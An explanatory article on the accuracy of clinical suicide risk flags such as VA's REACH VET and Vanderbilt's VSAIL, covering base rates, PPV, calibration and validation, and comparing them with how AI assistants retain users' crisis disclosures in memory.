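# Lessons from clinical suicide risk flagging for AI assistants that remember crises

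## What is a suicide risk flag, and what can an AI assistant remember of a crisis?

Suicide risk flagging means marking people a health system believes are at raised risk of suicide, so that staff who see them later know about the risk and can act on it. A clinician can set the mark, called a risk flag, by hand, or a computer can set it from records. Health systems have used both kinds for years, long enough for researchers to study how often the flags are right, how clinicians respond to them and what happens to the patients.

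The general-purpose AI assistants ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) can carry information about a user from one conversation into the next. People tell these assistants about suicidal thoughts, and that information can carry over too. Crisis memory is anything an assistant or its operator keeps about a user's earlier suicidal crisis and can use later. An operator that keeps it must decide, much as a hospital does with a suicide risk flag, who can see it, how long to keep it and what to do differently because of it.

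### Where clinical flags come from

A clinical flag usually starts with a screening question, a clinician's judgement or a statistical model. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), uses all three. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes them in detail.

At least once a year, VHA staff ask each patient a short set of questions from the Columbia scale about suicidal thoughts, plans and intent. If the answers are positive, a clinician must do a longer evaluation. Many clinics instead use a single question, the ninth item of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Such questions are quick and direct, but they miss many people at risk. McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation from VA's suicide prevention office, reports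 that patients who answered yes to the PHQ-9 item had a higher risk of suicide, but that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative. Some of these patients may have hidden their thoughts and others may have had none that day, but the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

The longer evaluation relies on the clinician's judgement. According to U.S. Medicine, the VA form covers five items on suicidal thoughts, behaviour and access to means, then 12 warning signs such as hopelessness, 12 risk factors such as recent losses and 14 protective factors such as social support. Without following a script, the clinician marks each as present or absent and uses the results to decide the patient's level of acute risk. "High" means that the patient intends to die and cannot stay safe without outside help, while "low" means no current intent, plan or preparation. If the risk is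 high, staff add a chart flag, which reduces the interview to a one-line notice that other staff see when they open the patient's electronic record.

A risk model estimates a person's chance of attempting or dying by suicide from data the health system already holds. It needs no interview and can score millions of people overnight.

### REACH VET, step by step

The best-known risk model in routine use is REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment), which VHA has run nationally since 2017. According to McCarthy, its developers took VHA records for each month from 2009 to 2011 and combined every patient who died by suicide with a 1% sample of those who survived the month. They fitted a logistic regression to one part of these data and checked it on the rest. A logistic regression multiplies each recorded fact by a weight, adds the results to get a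 score *s*, and converts it into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

The first version of VA's model had 381 variables, and the version that went into use had 61. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher VA brought in to refine the model, explains in Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that accuracy rises as variables are added, then flattens and eventually falls. The 61 variables included recent suicide attempts, diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder, certain prescriptions and the number of recent emergency visits. The model estimates the risk of suicide over the next 12 months, as *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* explains.

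Each month VHA staff run the model on the records of patients who have used VHA care in the past two years, and the programme lists the 0.1% with the highest predicted risk at each medical facility. Because the cut-off is based on rank within a facility, each facility lists the same share of its patients even when their overall risk changes, and a veteran who makes the list at one facility might miss it at another with higher-risk patients. At the seven facilities that GAO examined, the lists for June 2021 had between 16 and 46 names.

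The names appear on a dashboard. A REACH VET coordinator at the facility has a week to find a suitable clinician for each veteran, notify that clinician and record the notification. The clinician has the following week to check the veteran's record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments that nobody followed up. The clinician must also contact the veteran, explain the raised statistical risk, discuss what further care might help and document the work. Matthew Miller, VA's director of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that these calls have no script; the caller mentions the raised risk, offers resources and asks what the veteran would find useful. By McCarthy's figures, the share of listed veterans whom staff tried to reach rose from 43% in March 2017 to 99% in September 2021.

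Much of the list carries over from month to month. Between February 2017 and June 2021 the model identified 98,814 people a total of 351,234 times, so 72% of the identifications were repeats. For a repeat, the clinician decides whether to call again. About three quarters of the people identified had no chart flag before the model first listed them, but officials at all seven facilities told GAO that most of the veterans on their lists were already in care and familiar to them. One official thought the programme most helped people with a new cancer diagnosis, who have had no contact with mental health staff and whom the model identifies because they are so often in hospital.

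The 61 variables are from the original model, which VHA replaced in June 2025 with REACH VET 2.0. The new version uses 650 predictors and data from more than seven million veterans, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. It adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as predictors, and leaves out race and ethnicity. The programme had flagged more than 130,000 veterans by late 2025, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) lists it among the department's current uses of AI.

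### How to measure a flag

Suppose a flag marks 55% of the people it should and leaves 95% of the rest unmarked. The table shows the results for two groups of 10,000 people, one where the flag is for a rare event, such as a suicide attempt in the coming year, and one where it is for something ten times as common. All the numbers are invented.

| | Rare event | More common state |
|---|---|---|
| People who have it | 100 | 1,000 |
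| Base rate | 1% | 10% |
| Rightly flagged | 55 | 550 |
| Wrongly flagged | 495 | 450 |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 55% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 10% | 55% |

The base rate is the share of a population in which the event occurs over a stated period. It belongs to the population, and no improvement to the flag will change it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the event or state whom the flag catches, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the flag correctly leaves alone. Positive predictive value (PPV) turns the question round: of the people who carry the flag, how many have the event or state? In symbols, with *b* for the base rate,

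PPV = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. This is why the same flag is wrong nine times in ten in the first column but right more than half the time in the second. A clinician can learn very little about an individual patient from an "accuracy" figure quoted without a base rate.

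Setting the threshold is a separate choice. A programme that flags one patient in a thousand will miss most deaths unless risk is extremely concentrated. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the original model missed 98.1% of them.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a thousand people a 2% chance of an event, about 20 of them should have it. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities would make them too low but leave the patients in the same order. That order is enough to make REACH VET's monthly list, but telling a patient "your risk is 2%" requires calibration as well.

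### The ways an assistant can hold a crisis

The simplest form of crisis memory is the text of the current chat. If a user writes about wanting to die and asks about something else an hour later in the same chat, the model's input for that answer normally still includes the earlier messages. This requires no special feature, and a new chat starts without those messages.

Saved memories last from chat to chat. OpenAI introduced them in April 2024 as a list of separate details that ChatGPT writes down, often at the user's request. Claude organizes its memories by topic. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude stores nothing on sensitive subjects, including health, by default. A user can turn that category on. A notice then appears each time Claude saves such an item, and turning the category off again removes what Claude has saved.

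An assistant can also draw on past chats themselves. ChatGPT has done so since April 2025 through a background process. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this process goes through old conversations, works out what seems relevant and keeps the result up to date. In OpenAI's example, a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past event in memory once the date has passed. A suicidal crisis rarely has an end date, so it is harder to see how software should update its memory of one. Paying users of Claude can let it search their old conversations through a separate setting, so a crisis that Claude did not save as a memory may still turn up in a search.

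Users have less control over these stores than they might expect from the settings menu. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not delete a saved memory that came from it. If a user tells ChatGPT not to mention a subject again, it will bring the subject up less, but the original conversation remains. The memory summary that users see does not list everything ChatGPT can draw on. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains all this, and adds that switching memory off does not stop "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations".

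That clause refers to another kind of record, a note kept only for safety. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's version, called safety summaries, as short, factual, time-limited and separate from ordinary memory.

Operators also keep logs that only they can see. OpenAI may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. When human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety classification scores for up to seven. Users can tell Claude about their despair without breaching any policy, so many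 crises may never enter that log. For those that do, the score is a sort of risk flag, but the model may not have access to it when the user returns for a later chat.

### How far the comparison with a chart flag holds

A chart flag and a crisis memory both let a past event affect how a later encounter is understood. A nurse who opens a flagged record hears "I haven't been sleeping" differently. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its safety notes, saying that an ordinary-looking request can mean something else after earlier signs of distress.

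REACH VET leads to a call from a clinician who knows the patient's history and can book an appointment, whereas a crisis memory usually leads to a differently worded reply. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one optional exception, in which an adult user names someone OpenAI may notify.

No one has settled in advance what the operator owes the user, either. A VHA clinician already has a duty towards the patient on the list, and VA guidance sets the deadlines. Google tells people not to rely on Gemini for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI offers health organisations a contract for handling patient data under US privacy law, but the contract does not cover ChatGPT's newer memory system, and OpenAI tells those customers not to enter patient information while using that system.

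ChatGPT also has far more users than VHA has patients. VHA treats about six million people a year, and 0.1% of them is 6,000. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and 0.1% of every 100 million would be 100,000 people, none of whom would have a coordinator.

An assistant also works from different data, which has some advantages. REACH VET uses diagnoses, prescriptions and visits, while an assistant has the person's own words, sometimes written at the worst point of a crisis. It also reaches people whom no clinic sees. About three in five of the veterans who died by suicide in 2019 had received no VHA care in that year or the year before. But the assistant has no chart to check the words against, and the user may be writing a novel, asking on behalf of a friend or sharing an account with a sibling. If a user doesn't mention suicide, that is weak evidence of safety, judging by the patients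 who screened negative on the PHQ-9.

### Prediction and recognition

REACH VET is a predictive tool that estimates whether someone will die by suicide within a year. The person may feel perfectly well when it flags them, as some of the cancer patients it flagged did. A screening question is meant to recognise whether someone is having suicidal thoughts now. People often call both tasks "detecting suicide risk", and then wrongly treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

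Prediction and recognition differ in ways that matter for an assistant. A prediction can only be checked later, and for any individual it may never be clear whether it was right, since a flagged patient who survives the year may have been a false alarm or may have survived because somebody phoned. Recognition can be checked much sooner, by asking the person. The base rates also differ, because suicidal thoughts are much more common than suicide deaths, and more common still among people who have just written something despairing. A system for recognising present distress can therefore reach a respectable PPV with a sensitivity and specificity that would be far too low for forecasting deaths. The table, which uses invented figures, shows the size of the effect.

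VHA sensibly uses REACH VET predictions to decide which patients to ask about recent suicidal thoughts. Its guidance has clinicians ask these patients directly and use the answers to guide their care.

Remembering a crisis makes it harder to separate recognizing suicide risk from predicting it. When a user tells an assistant in March that they want to die, the assistant's task is to recognize the crisis, and the evidence is as good as it will ever be. If the assistant still remembers that statement in June and answers a question about sleep more cautiously because of it, it is using the statement as a predictor, much as REACH VET uses a past attempt among its 61 variables. The statement may be a useful predictor, but how well the assistant understood the user in March doesn't show how well the statement predicts their risk in June.

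## How many flagged people go on to attempt or die by suicide?

Of the about 6,300 veterans REACH VET flags each month, three or four die by suicide within 30 days. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, recomputed the scores of all VHA patients alive at the start of each of five months in 2018. They identified the top 0.1% and checked the records for suicides and attempts that occurred in the next 30 days. The table shows their monthly averages.

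| Average month, 2018 | Flagged | Not flagged | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,276 | 6,270,833 | 6,277,109 |
| Deaths by suicide | 3.4 | 175.6 | 179 |
| Attempts and deaths together | 325 | 1,911 | 2,236 |

Dividing 3.4 by 6,276 gives a PPV of 0.054%, or about 1,850 flagged people for every flagged person who died. Dividing 3.4 by 179 gives a sensitivity of 1.9%, so 98.1% of deaths were missed. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only three or four deaths a month. The 95% confidence interval for the PPV runs from 0.034% to 0.087%, or from about 2,900 flagged people per death to about 1,150.

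These are one-month figures, and PPV rises with the length of follow-up. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* gives REACH VET's prediction window as 12 months, while Harris and colleagues describe a 30-day prediction and counted deaths over that period. If patients stayed at the flagged group's level of risk for a year, about 0.65% would die by suicide, or about one in 150. That is the appropriate figure for comparing REACH VET with a model that predicts over a year.

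PPV is low partly because programmes flag far more people than will die. If a programme flags 6,276 people in a month when 179 patients will die, its PPV cannot exceed 179/6,276, or just over 2.8%, even if the list includes everyone who will die. REACH VET's PPV is about a fiftieth of that maximum, and this shortfall is due to the model. A shorter list would raise the maximum, but with the same model it would include even fewer of the patients who die.

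The flag does identify patients at higher risk. Each month, the REACH VET list of 6,276 names included three or four people who died by suicide that month, whereas a random list of the same size would include one about twice a year. Harris and colleagues estimated that flagged patients died by suicide at 19 times the rate of other patients. VA's developers had reported a ratio of about 30 for the original model and a sensitivity of only 2.2% for the 61-variable version, so VA should have expected the share of deaths that the list missed. The developers had not reported the PPV.

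### Counting attempts as well

REACH VET's positive predictive value (PPV) is much higher when attempts are counted along with deaths. About 325 people on an average list attempted or died by suicide within 30 days, for a PPV of 5.2%, or one in 19 flagged people. The list missed 85.5% of the people who attempted or died by suicide in that period. The highest PPV possible for a list of that size also rises, to about 36%.

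This PPV is nearly a hundred times the PPV for deaths alone. The higher base rate of attempts explains a factor of about 12.5. The rest comes from sensitivity, which rises from 1.9% to 14.5%, even though VA built the model to predict deaths. Attempts are probably easier for it to predict because past attempts are among its inputs and people who have attempted suicide often do so again. The data may also make the model look better than it is. An attempt counts only if it reaches VA's records, and staff are more likely to hear about one from a patient they see often, as they do many of the people on the list.

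Harris and colleagues also looked at veterans who had used VA's programmes for people in jail, before the courts or leaving prison. Their suicide rate was 83 per 100,000 a year, against 34 for all VHA patients, and the PPV for deaths was about twice as high, at 0.1%. The list missed 82% of their deaths, compared with 98% overall. But the model flagged 1.5% of this group, fifteen times the share it flags overall, and a longer list catches more people, so the lower miss rate is not necessarily a gain in accuracy. The whole group had only 3.4 deaths a month, so the confidence interval for the share missed runs from 57% to 97%.

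All these figures may understate the model's accuracy, because VHA staff were already phoning people on the list in 2018, and each death that a call prevented would count as a false alarm. Harris and colleagues think this effect was minimal, since an earlier evaluation had found no effect of the programme on suicide deaths. Even if the calls had prevented half the deaths on the list, the PPV without the calls would have been only about 0.11%. The age of the figures is a more serious limit, because VHA has since moved to REACH VET 2.0, and the 2018 figures don't measure the new model's accuracy.

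### Do newer methods do better?

REACH VET's original model was a logistic regression, and machine learning might predict better. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies that used machine learning to predict suicide, self-harm that led to hospital treatment, or both. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 events, and 44 of them had been published since 2020.

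Pooled specificity ranged from 91% to 95%, and pooled sensitivity from 45% to 82%, depending on the outcome and the type of study. The 82% comes only from case-control studies of self-harm. In cohort studies, which track outcomes in a defined group of patients, sensitivity was 45% for suicide and 46% for self-harm, so the models classed as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide.

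Even 45% is far higher than REACH VET's 1.9%, but the two figures come from different thresholds. Where a study gave results for several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the 5% of people with the highest predicted risk. At VHA, that threshold would put about 314,000 people on the list every month.

The studies are weak. Spittal and colleagues judged three of the 53 to be at low risk of bias, 26 at high risk and 24 unclear. The most common clear fault was in how patients were selected. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are much more positive about prediction, but in their review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, they rated the development of all 167 models at high risk of bias. Researchers had tested only 8% of the models on a separate set of patients, and many had not properly corrected for a model's tendency to perform better on the data used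 to build it.

### The same flag at different base rates

Sensitivity and specificity combine into a single number, the positive likelihood ratio:

LR = sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

The positive likelihood ratio is how many times more common a flag is among people who will have the predicted event than among people who won't. Pooled values in the meta-analysis ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, below the 10 that Spittal and colleagues treat as the minimum for a clinically meaningful test.

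With *b* again standing for the base rate, the formula for PPV rearranges to

PPV / (1 − PPV) = LR × *b* / (1 − *b*).

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a suicide attempt or death among flagged people equal the odds in the whole group multiplied by the flag's likelihood ratio.

Suppose the ratio is 10. About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide in a year, which is odds of 1 to 9,999. A flag raises the odds to 10 to 9,999, which gives a PPV of 0.1%. Among people who have left hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 2% die by suicide within a year. Their odds rise from 2 to 98 to 20 to 98, which gives a PPV of 17% (20/118). About 16% of these patients harm themselves again and return to hospital within the year. For that outcome, the odds rise from 16 to 84 to 160 to 84, which gives a PPV of 66%.

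Spittal and colleagues did the calculation for six combinations of outcome and population:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV if LR = 10 | PPV if LR = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% | 43% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
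| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% | 91% |

The same rule applies to REACH VET. At its very strict threshold, the likelihood ratio for suicide works out to about 19, roughly twice the pooled figure. The PPV is still tiny because fewer than three in 100,000 VHA patients die by suicide each month. The top row would apply to a system that tried to predict suicide among the general public, including chatbot users.

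The bottom row is less encouraging than it looks because it covers repeat self-harm, which most people survive, over a full year. Clinicians planning a discharge care most about the next few days or weeks. About 2.1% of patients harm themselves in the four weeks after leaving a psychiatric hospital, compared with 6.5% over the year. At a base rate of 2.1%, even a likelihood ratio of 20 gives a PPV of only 30%. Ratios that high usually require a specificity of 97% or more, and a threshold strict enough to achieve that will miss most of the patients who go on to harm themselves.

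Flagging works better within a group already at higher risk. In *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020) built a model for VHA patients leaving psychiatric wards. About 3 in 1,000 of these patients died by suicide within a year. Among the 5% with the highest predicted risk, 12 in 1,000 did, and they accounted for 22% of the deaths. The researchers estimate that flagging the 10% at highest predicted risk would include about 4% of all VHA patients who die by suicide. REACH VET includes about 2% with a list of similar size.

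### Why some studies report a PPV of 80% or more

Several of the 53 studies report PPVs above 80%, and most of those are case-control studies. In this design, researchers start with people who have already had the event and choose how many people who haven't to compare them with. With one control for every case, the base rate in the study is 50%, however rare the event is outside the study, and a likelihood ratio of 10 then gives a PPV of 91%.

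In one Turkish study in the meta-analysis, 45% of the 218 participants had attempted suicide, and the PPV was 83.5%. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 2.1%, the yearly rate of self-harm in the cohort studies, the PPV would be about 12%.

The choice of controls can also distort sensitivity and specificity. The Turkish researchers compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people, but clinicians have to tell one distressed patient from another, which is harder. Such easy comparisons may partly explain why pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in case-control studies and 46% in cohort studies.

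Spittal and colleagues corrected for the artificial base rates by applying the cohort studies' rates throughout. The PPV was then 16% to 17% for self-harm and 6% for suicide. The case-control figure may still be too high because the correction does not remove bias from a badly chosen control group.

### Is a low PPV a reason to stop?

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than earlier paper risk scales. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) make a similar criticism in *Pokorny's complaint*. They revisit a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false alarms and more than half of the suicides came from the low-risk group. They argue that later prospective studies found much the same, and that services should give all their patients an adequate standard of care instead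 of sorting them by risk. Spittal and colleagues similarly want everyone treated by a hospital for self-harm to receive a needs assessment and proven aftercare.

Kessler and colleagues reply that PPV is the wrong test. What matters is net benefit, which weighs the good done by acting on correct flags against the harm and expense of acting on wrong ones. In its simplest form,

net benefit = (true positives − *w* × false positives) / *N*,

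where *N* is the number of people the model scores and *w* is the cost of acting on one false positive divided by the gain from acting on one true positive. Net benefit is above zero whenever the ratio of true to false positives is greater than *w*.

On the REACH VET list, about one person dies by suicide for every 1,850 who do not. Acting on the list is worthwhile if the gain from acting on one person who would otherwise die outweighs the downsides of doing the same for 1,850 people who would live anyway. That is plausible for a phone call and a chart check, but very hard to believe for an involuntary admission. The gain also depends on how likely the action is to work. If a call prevented one death in ten, VHA would need to contact about 18,500 flagged people for each life saved. If calls prevented no deaths, they would need some other benefit to justify them.

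Kessler and colleagues compare suicide models with statins. Doctors prescribe statins to adults with mildly raised cholesterol, although only 0.75% of them a year would otherwise develop the disease the drugs are meant to prevent. The yearly suicide rate among patients flagged by REACH VET is not far below that. However, the case for statins also depends on knowing how well they work. Kessler and colleagues cite nearly 500 person-years of treatment for each case prevented, which implies that statins prevent roughly a quarter of cases. They had no such figure for the intensive follow-up they wanted to offer after discharge, and they say it might not work.

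A 2021 simulation study, *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, shows how low the required PPV can be if the intervention is assumed to work. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues modelled US adults with a primary care doctor and counted a programme as cost-effective if it gained a year of healthy life for $150,000 or less. The table shows the two interventions they considered.

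| | Safety plan and follow-up calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed reduction in attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Health care cost per person | $96 | $1,088 |
| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

REACH VET's PPVs of 5.2% for attempts and deaths in a single month and 0.65% for deaths on a yearly basis are both well above these thresholds. The comparison is loose because VHA patients differ from the simulated ones, but it shows that a PPV can seem too low to be useful and still be high enough to justify an inexpensive action.

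The result depends on the simulation's assumptions. Ross and colleagues took the reductions in attempts from pooled trials and assumed they would be the same at every level of risk. They also gave every attempt the same chance of being fatal, so a 17% fall in attempts necessarily meant a 17% fall in deaths. Their inputs include appointments, calls and the patient's time, but leave out the distress or loss of trust that a false alarm might cause. Spittal and colleagues add that when sensitivity is below 50%, most of the people who needed the intervention don't get it.

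Some who favour judging tools by net benefit are just as cautious about the current ones. *Suicide prediction models* (2019), a review that recommends this approach, concedes that the tools had little clinical value at the time and might sometimes do more harm than good. It also says that better tools could not be judged fairly without evidence on whether the interventions work.

In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), of Oxford, make a broader case for prediction and list four misconceptions among critics. Critics assume that a tool must sort people into high and low risk, when it could report a probability. They judge models by PPV and sensitivity, which change with the threshold, although the right threshold depends on the decision. They dismiss models' ability to rank patients as too poor without considering what is achievable elsewhere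 in medicine. And they conclude from accuracy alone that a model is useless in the clinic, which only a study of its use can establish. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that a low PPV may be acceptable if the label does no harm and the action has other benefits, such as fewer accidental deaths. Fazel helped develop several of the Oxford risk calculators and declares that interest.

In the group's 2025 review, Seyedsalehi and colleagues called blanket criticism of the models "not evidence-based", a few weeks after Spittal and colleagues had published nearly the opposite verdict. The two reviews disagree less about the numbers than these verdicts suggest. Seyedsalehi and colleagues looked mainly at how well models rank patients by risk. In tests on new patients, when one person went on to have the event and another did not, the typical model gave the first person the higher score about 81% of the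 time. Spittal and colleagues also found that models rank people fairly well. But a model can rank people well and still have a very low PPV when the event is rare, and using its scores to decide who gets treatment requires a threshold.

The defenders' other argument is that clinicians predict badly too. Kessler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 13 studies in which clinicians' judgement at discharge predicted suicide little better than several individual facts about the patient did. Another, of seven studies, found only a weak link between clinicians' assessments and later suicide among patients treated after suicidal behaviour. If staff ration care by their sense of who is at risk, a model might judge that risk more accurately. To show that, researchers would have to test clinicians and models on the same patients, and check whether clinicians who see the model's score make better decisions.

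The critics can answer that clinicians should stop rationing care by risk, whether a person or a model estimates that risk. This works only where there is enough care for everyone. Providing that much care is a realistic aim for people who come to hospital after self-harm, who are a fairly small group with a high base rate and several treatments that reduce repetition. VHA cannot phone 6.28 million patients every month, so if it makes such calls, it needs a way to choose whom to phone.

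## Can the scores be read as probabilities, and for which patients?

A health system only needs to rank its patients by risk to choose whom to phone. It also needs good calibration if it acts on the probability itself, for instance by offering a safety plan (a short written plan of warning signs, coping steps and people to contact) to everyone whose predicted risk is above 3%.

The table shows an invented clinic with 10,000 patients in three groups. Model A predicts four times each group's true risk of an attempt, and Model B predicts a quarter of it.

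| Group | Patients | True risk | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 0.25% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Middle | 1,500 | 1% | 4% | 0.25% |
| High | 500 | 4% | 16% | 1% |

Both models rank the groups correctly. At a 3% threshold, the clinic should offer safety plans to the 500 patients in the high group. With Model A it would offer them to 2,000 patients, and with Model B to nobody. Model A also predicts 220 attempts when only 55 will occur.

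Errors like these arise easily when a model moves from one setting to another. In the data for *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, patients attempted suicide within 90 days of 0.65% of visits to mental health specialists and 0.33% of general medical visits. A model trained only on the specialist visits could give probabilities about twice as high as they should be in general clinics, unless its predictors explained the whole difference in rates.

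### Testing a model in silence

VSAIL (Vanderbilt Suicide Attempt and Ideation Likelihood) is a risk model from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Its developers trained it on 3,250 people who had attempted suicide and 12,695 who had not, a rate of about one in five. Researchers often add extra cases of a rare event to give the algorithm enough to learn from. At the medical center itself, about one attempt occurred for every 900 predictions, so the developers expected the model's probabilities to be wrong.

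*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) measured how wrong VSAIL's predictions were by running it from June 2019 to April 2020 without showing anyone the results. Whenever an adult registered for a hospital stay, an emergency visit or day surgery, the software used the patient's age, sex, race, neighbourhood deprivation, and past five years of diagnoses, prescriptions and visits to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The researchers compared 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients with the suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts that staff later recorded. They could not count deaths by suicide because the medical center lacked data on causes of death.

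Clinicians did not see the scores during Vanderbilt's test, so they could not act on them and change the outcomes. REACH VET is harder to judge on data from years when staff were already phoning people, because those calls may have changed what happened. Vanderbilt tried showing alerts only later, in a trial run by Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025).

In the first five months, VSAIL's predictions failed a standard test of calibration. In departments that screened every patient for suicidal thoughts, VSAIL predicted a risk of 4% or more in 3,155 cases. An attempt followed in seven of them (0.22%), so the predicted risks were at least 18 times the observed rate.

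Walsh and colleagues then used the outcomes from those five months to correct the predictions for the next five. The method, logistic recalibration, usually replaces the model's probability *p* with a new one, *q*, such that

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A perfectly calibrated model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A *b* below 1 means the original probabilities were too spread out. For attempts across the whole medical center, the study's estimates were *a* = −5.492 and *b* = 0.189. With those values, an original probability of 1% for an attempt in the next month becomes 0.17%, 4% becomes 0.23%, and 50% becomes 0.41%, or about one in 240.

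After recalibration, the predictions passed the calibration test. This is fairly weak evidence that they were right, because the whole study included only 129 suicide attempts, and a calibration test with so few events can miss sizeable errors. Still, recalibration took little effort and didn't require a new model.

### Where the ranking fails

Recalibration cannot improve a model's ranking of patients, because it keeps them in the same order as long as *b* is positive.

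Researchers usually measure ranking by the AUROC, also called the C statistic, which is how often a patient who has the event gets a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. VSAIL reached 0.9 in development. The live results were lower, and they varied a great deal between departments:

| | Suicidal thoughts | Suicide attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole medical center | 0.836 | 0.797 |
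| Emergency department | 0.777 | 0.700 |
| Adult hospital | 0.770 | 0.842 |
| Psychiatric inpatients | 0.634 | 0.544 |

VSAIL's best result for the whole medical center, 0.836, was for predicting suicidal thoughts, although its developers had trained it on attempts. Among psychiatric inpatients, it predicted attempts little better than chance.

Walsh and colleagues suggest some reasons. A diagnosis of depression sets a patient apart on a surgical ward but not on a psychiatric one. Psychiatric staff also treat suicidal thoughts, and if they help the highest-risk patients most, the model's best predictions will look wrong. The psychiatric group was small too, with 2,905 patients.

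The overall figure probably also looks so good because it mixes patients from different departments. For suicidal thoughts, the AUROC for the whole medical center is higher than in any of the three departments. Many of the pairs used to calculate it are easy to rank, such as a psychiatric inpatient and someone who has come in for day surgery. A psychiatrist has to choose between patients on the same ward, and for that purpose the relevant figure is 0.634.

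AUROC also depends on the outcome being predicted. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* applied one method to one group of veterans and reported an AUROC of 0.741 for a broad outcome but only 0.665 for deaths by suicide. A difference in AUROC between studies with different outcomes or patients is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

### Taking a model to new patients

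In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two published models on the records of 16,835 adults at an Indian Health Service facility in the southwestern US. Most were American Indian, while Vanderbilt's validation study had reported none. The patients who attempted or died by suicide were 30 years old on average, ten years younger than the others, and age is an important input to many risk models. Researchers use the term "dataset shift" for such a difference between the development data and the new population.

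Haroz and colleagues expected both models to do badly. The Vanderbilt model did, with an AUROC of 0.68 for attempts within 90 days, hardly better than the 0.66 for the facility's existing screening. The Mental Health Research Network model, which is simpler and includes PHQ-9 answers and past attempts among its inputs, reached 0.81. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* reports 0.83 for a model that researchers later built from this facility's own data. The locally built model was therefore only slightly better than the best imported one, but only a local test could have shown which imported model would work better there.

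Even the better model was not clearly superior to asking people. To catch about 35% of attempts, staff would have had to evaluate 39 visits per attempt caught with the existing screening, 50 with the network's model and 172 with Vanderbilt's. However, the screening could not catch a larger share, and it identified none of the people who died. With the network's model, staff could lower the threshold and catch 70% of attempts, but they would have to evaluate 123 visits for each one.

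Retraining helped much more in the US Navy. In *External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian-Based Suicide Risk Model*, Ripperger, Kolli and colleagues (2023) tested a civilian model on 260,583 service members at naval clinics. It had an AUROC of 0.77 and was poorly calibrated. Retraining it on naval data raised the AUROC to 0.92. That figure may overstate how well the model forecasts, because the outcome included suicidal behaviour recorded on the day of the visit, so part of the gain could come from recognising crises that had already begun.

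### Race and the problem of small numbers

Walsh and colleagues also compared groups of patients by the number needed to screen, which is 1/PPV. In VSAIL's highest-risk group, staff would have had to screen 271 patients to find one who went on to attempt suicide.

| Patients | Number needed to screen |
|---|---|
| Men | 256 |
| Women | 323 |
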